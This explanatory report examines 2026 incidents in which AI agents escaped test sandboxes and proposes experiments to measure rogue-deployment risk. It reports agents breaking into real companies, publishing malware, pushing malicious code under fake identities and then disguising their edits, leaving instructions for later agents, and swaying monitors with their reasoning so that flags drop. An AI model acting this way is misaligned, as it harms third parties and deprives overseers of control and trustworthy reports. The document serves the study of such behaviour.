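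Some limits lie outside computing. A new drug needs clinical trials that can last 10 to 15 years, and no amount of intelligence will make it possible to forecast the weather precisely a year ahead. Other limits concern what AI learns well. Narayanan expects self-improvement to work on things a machine can check, such as speed and efficiency, and to do much less for creativity, which nobody knows how to score. In his group's measurements, the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters because an agent that succeeds 70% of the time is useful if it solves the same 70% of tasks every time, but not useful for many purposes if it fails unpredictably at any of them.

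Part of this is already outdated. Narayanan said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to making the great surprising connections of human science. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A defender of Narayanan's view could fairly reply that a proof is the kind of work a machine can check, but then checkable work includes much of what people used to call creativity.

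The argument is strong as a case against sudden change across the whole economy, and nothing that happened in July weakens it. It is weaker as a case against a rogue deployment. Hospitals and law firms may take decades to reorganise around AI, but a hidden group of agents would need only the company that built them to do so, and AI companies adopt their own products faster than anyone else. Within one summer, OpenAI's researchers went from using less agent time than human time to using three times as much. Unreliability is also less of an obstacle to a rogue deployment. A business can't use an accounting agent that fails three times in ten, but a group of intruders can succeed despite hundreds of failures if a few attempts work and the rest of the group can copy them.

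Despite their different labels, Narayanan and Cotra both want people to stop short of handing over control to AI systems. Narayanan says that a future in which AI systems own and run companies would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems were well behaved. He thinks people will have decades to decide, while Cotra is not sure they will have years.

### Whether better containment would be enough

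Many software and security experts drew the simpler lesson from July that the test had too few controls. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compared the attack to a virus escaping from a laboratory because the people in charge had put too few controls in place. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* cites experts who thought the agents might not have got out without a flaw in the security around the test. OpenAI stresses that the models were running without the safeguards, instructions and automatic review that its products have, and that the main one was a research prototype it never meant to release.

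The last point is only partly reassuring, because AI companies have research prototypes with few safeguards internally, which is where a rogue deployment would start. Better containment still helps. After discovering the break-in, OpenAI shut down the service that provided its training sandboxes, restored it with much tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

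A company can apparently tighten security around its most dangerous model without halting research. In August, OpenAI moved its model Astra into more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have hacking abilities at the framework's "Critical" level. The computing power going to models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but OpenAI found that its researchers switched to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Because research continues on other models, securing one also does little to delay the next.

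Containment is hardest to maintain when agents automate research. An agent can practise hacking in a sealed sandbox, but one that is supposed to improve the company's models needs access to its code, its training machines and eventually its weights. A rogue deployment would need the same things. Companies in a race also have reasons to grant this access early. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, partly for this reason, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

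Cotra's six-month estimate depends on security staying roughly as it is, so she and the advocates of containment disagree less about what would help than about whether companies will do it in time. She would also address the motive by removing the training tasks that reward cheating. Cotra warns that catching cheating is not an adequate substitute, because if a company discards only the attempts its monitor flags, training still rewards any cheating the monitor missed.

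## What evidence would strengthen or weaken the argument

Cotra and Newport drew opposite conclusions from the same attack, so another like it would probably change few minds. An experiment is more useful when the two sides expect different results. People who accept the argument expect an agent's powers to do more together than separately, and expect agents to exceed their limits even on ordinary jobs. Sceptics expect these problems to diminish once developers fix the tasks and the instructions. Five experiments could help decide between them.

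### Switching the powers on separately

One experiment would keep the model and tasks the same and vary only the computer. The operator can switch network access, lasting storage and contact with other agents on or off separately, which makes eight combinations. For each combination, researchers would record how many tasks the agents solve and how many agents do something the operator has not permitted, such as opening a file marked private.

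This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 agents work under each combination.

| Network | Lasting storage | Contact | Tasks solved (invented) | Agents that crossed a boundary (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 40% | 0.2% |
| On | Off | Off | 50% | 1.0% |
| Off | On | Off | 44% | 0.3% |
| Off | Off | On | 43% | 0.3% |
| On | On | Off | 54% | 1.1% |
| On | Off | On | 53% | 1.1% |
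| Off | On | On | 47% | 0.4% |
| On | On | On | 57% | 6.0% |

If the powers act independently, adding their separate effects to the starting figure should give the figure in the last row. For solving tasks, 40 + 10 + 4 + 3 makes 57, which matches the last row. For boundary crossing, 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 makes 1.2%, but the last row has 6.0%, five times as much. Such a result would strongly support the claim that the combination matters, and an operator who had tested the powers only singly or in pairs would have missed it. If the last figure were about 1.2%, operators could deal with each power separately, and premise 5 would be weaker. If the boundary-crossing rate were 0.2% in every row, the computer would have no effect on it.

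A network also gives an agent more boundaries to cross, so the researchers should count only crossings that are possible in all eight rows. Because agents in contact copy each other, the 60 agents behind the 6.0% might all have followed one agent's idea. The researchers would therefore need many separate groups of agents rather than one large group.

Published research covers parts of this design. Cheng and colleagues tested models with and without the whole computer, but measured only success. Anthropic measured boundary crossing while changing one detail at a time in what the model read, but didn't vary what its computer could do. It ran this experiment after finding that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had mistaken a real company for its fictional target, which had almost the same name.

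Anthropic replayed that run from points in the attack. In these replays, Opus 4.7 responded to whether it had permission, but hardly at all to evidence that the target was real. It engaged with the company's system in about 69% of replays, and adding a record that showed the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, nearly all of it just reading, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

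### Keeping or wiping the memory

Researchers could test premise 4 by giving two copies of an agent the same 500 jobs in the same order. One copy would keep its notes and saved programs, and the other would start each job with a clean disk. Every 50 jobs, the researchers would check how many jobs each copy was getting right, whether it still refused harmful requests and whether it crossed boundaries.

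The premise gains support if the copy with a memory keeps increasing its lead, or if its behaviour moves away from what the developer tested. It loses support if the lead stops growing after a few dozen jobs and the behaviour stays the same. If success levelled off while refusals kept falling, the agent would have changed after testing, which supports premise 4, but there would be no sign of the compounding gains that worry people about automated research.

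The misevolution study was a short version of this experiment and found a large drop in refusals after three rounds. Voyager's saved programs sped up four new tasks. Neither study ran long enough to show whether such effects keep growing.

Wiping an agent's memory is also hard because the agent can leave information outside its own computer. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking tests in which one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, later agents found and used these instructions, which clearing the agents' own disks would not have removed.

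### Carrying lessons over to unrelated work

An agent that improves only at the job it practises is much less worrying than one that improves at everything. Researchers could let an agent practise bookkeeping, for example, and then test it on chemistry against a copy that had not practised and another that had only read the same material. Gains in chemistry would support the step from premise 4 to premise 5, and gains confined to bookkeeping would count against it.

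The results so far vary by model. The small Qwen3 model got better at mathematics by practising on unrelated texts in a sandbox, while the stronger Qwen3-Coder barely improved.

Habits learned in training can carry over to new tasks, as skills can. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the July attack, in which an agent faced a hacking task with no honest solution and could find notes from other agents on how to break into Hugging Face. None of the eight released models Anthropic tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs.

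Better habits also carry over from training. Anthropic took a half-trained copy of its model Claude Mythos 5 and gave it extra practice on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, rewarding it only for accepting failure. It then tested the copy for "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way favours carrying on. The copy's average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The released Mythos 5, which did not have the extra practice, scored 4.1.

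All of these lessons are in the model's weights. Most agents that people use keep what they learn in files, so the experiment would need to cover notes and saved programs as well.

### Solvable tasks under ordinary instructions

Many of the worst incidents of 2026 involved hacking tasks that were impossible or nearly impossible, with some safeguards switched off. Sceptics blame these conditions for the agents' behaviour. A fairer test of everyday risk would use tasks that people have already solved by permitted means, and the harness, instructions and filters that customers get. The sceptics' explanation would be much more plausible if agents almost never crossed boundaries in such a test, and hard to defend if they still did so at a steady rate.

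Establishing that a model almost never crosses a boundary takes many runs. If *n* independent runs produce no crossing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. So 300 clean runs rule out a rate above 1%. A company with millions of users needs to know about rates as low as one in 100,000, and ruling out a rate above that takes 300,000 clean runs.

The Cornell study is somewhat reassuring because its agents almost never misbehaved when their jobs went smoothly. AISI's findings are less reassuring because, in some runs, agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. But the task was to hack, and AISI had turned the filters off, so these runs don't establish how agents behave in ordinary work.

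The runs should also be long, because instructions may lose their effect as a run goes on. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the record of one Mythos 5 run, telling the model to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

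A model's record in public use is also evidence of how safe it is. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Neither organisation knew then that an early version of the model had broken into a real system during a test in January, which Anthropic discovered only in August. Although the break-in did not happen in public use, it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months.

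### The trend across model generations

Premise 5 would look stronger if more capable models crossed boundaries at least as often as less capable ones, since a more capable model can do more damage each time. It would look weaker if the rate of crossings fell steadily over several generations of models from several companies.

Anthropic has run a version of this test on eight of its own models, with a simulated internet and simulated victims. In one scenario, the agent could retrieve a hidden piece of data only by going outside the limits of the task. Anthropic counted the runs in which the agent did something severely harmful, such as breaking into another organisation's system or planting malicious code. In the other, the agent had an ordinary programming job that it could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

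| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking task | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox mostly fell in newer models, while the first column shows no clear trend. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in every scenario, though its sandbox figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. It also warns against taking the rates literally, because the AI system that ran the scenarios was trying to draw out bad behaviour. The Cornell researchers found that some unsafe acts became more common in newer OpenAI models.

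Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early tasks that taught the model to respect limits and one without. Staff found the version without these tasks much more usable, and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two, so Anthropic released that version. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. So training can lower the rate of boundary crossing, but a company may have commercial reasons to accept a higher rate.

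### What the incident record counts

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the widest collection of cases. It concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR thought the agents were far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

The report drew on 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes where they came from. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. An AI agent found another 24 by searching public documents, and METR believes most of these happened in real use. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. The agent both overstepped and deceived in 25 of the 44 incidents. No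 agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

AISI's count is smaller but easier to interpret. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times, across two versions and seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and some prompts wrongly led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. In the worst case, the one Moody described, an agent running on Mythos 5 used invented identities to try to get a real open-source project to accept malicious code. It first researched the project's maintainers, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

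After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of those runs. The agents had been told that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up by Anthropic and the testing company Irregular gave them access. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Opus 4.7 copied and deleted a real company's user data. An unreleased research model broke into another company after scanning about 9,000 targets.

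The January case came to light later. The agent had accidentally cut itself off from its target and used a command to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept it running. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into someone else's system.

Meta disclosed its own case on August 5, saying in a statement reported by CTV News that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service after Irregular mistakenly left internet access open. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) noted in a letter to Meta that these findings were preliminary. Google later confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, again during a test run by Irregular, according to Willison (2026).

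These cases involve different companies, but they are less independent than they appear because several used the same tester's environments. Still, models from three companies behaved similarly when they found an open connection, and that similarity is hard to attribute to one company's training.

### Why a count is not a rate

METR's 44 incidents would be alarming if they came from 1,000 runs, but much less so if they came from 100 million. METR doesn't give the total number of runs, and could not easily do so for cases it found in other people's documents. Readers also can't use the list to compare companies, because 21 of the 24 public cases came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more.

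According to AISI's published totals, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models had no recorded cases in 44 runs between them. With so few runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Even that range assumes the runs were independent, which they were not, because later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

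An incident rate can mislead even when the total number of runs is known, because it depends on which runs are counted. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. It found no further cases as serious, which makes seven runs in all, or about one in 69 million. Yet when Anthropic put Mythos 5 in a simulation of the situation that had led to trouble, the model did something severely harmful 82% of the time. The most useful total would count only the runs in which an agent was stuck and had a forbidden way out.

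Automated counting adds its own errors. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to write its entries, and it appears to have listed the Meta case twice. One entry, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), reports that the model altered another company's internal systems, while the other, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), reports no damage.

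Experts also disagree about what the cases have in common. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell largely agrees with Woodward that the agents did what people had asked of them. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the incidents involved different failures but shared a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn thinks that if the same behaviour keeps appearing at companies with billions of dollars at stake, it must be hard to remove. Martin's point explains why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but somebody has to study the models to find out why they behaved as they did.

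### Investigating an agent's tendencies

On July 28, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate a serious incident, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause, such as training that had rewarded similar behaviour, and check whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

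To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour goes away. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

Anthropic's change of mind shows why rerunning the model matters. In July, it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had believed they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, its newest, had stopped when it realised its target was real. By early September, Anthropic had replayed that moment many times, and the model stopped in only about 5.5% of the replays, so its original good behaviour may have been luck.

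The account of Mythos 5 also changed. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified the system as real about 1% of the time. When Anthropic added stronger signs that one target was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet deterred it.

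*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful act alone does not show that a model knowingly defied its developer, because the model may have misunderstood. The post calls the work of telling defiance from misunderstanding "model forensics".

### Who controls the evidence

So far, outsiders have investigated only what companies let them. OpenAI restricted METR's investigation of the July attack to certain dates, limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning METR could quote, and suggested changes to its report. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but admits that when making some judgement calls it considered that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It lasts at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows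 Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. Anthropic found the January incident while assembling transcripts for METR, so preparing for an outside investigation has already produced evidence.

Experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. They say no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical side of the Hugging Face attack. Without such a body, the public record depends on what companies look for and choose to report. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins.

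### Models that recognise tests, and models that grade them

Recognising a test may have made the models in Anthropic's simulations behave worse, whereas researchers usually worry that it makes a model behave better. Every time a model did something severely harmful in the hacking task, it had first correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. The newer models might therefore behave better on the real internet than the table suggests. But Mythos 5 had also said that it was in a simulation when it published real malware, so a model that believes nothing is real can still do real harm.

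Asking the model what it believed doesn't resolve this. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when Anthropic told it that the operators would not read them.

Like the July investigation, METR's relied on AI to analyse AI. METR had Claude Opus 4.7 score the severity of its 44 incidents, seven of which came from that model's own system card. An AI agent also ran Anthropic's first search for incidents, and it missed the set of transcripts that contained the January case.

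An agent's reasoning can also sway the model monitoring it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous conduct, on the record of Mythos 5's attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

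Anthropic trusts its AI graders more for comparisons than for absolute rates. A grader that misses a third of all crossings would still show which condition in an experiment is worst, as long as it misses the same share in each. The monitor's failure is a reason to check that assumption, because a model whose output includes persuasive justifications could get a better score than one that behaves the same way but outputs less explanation.
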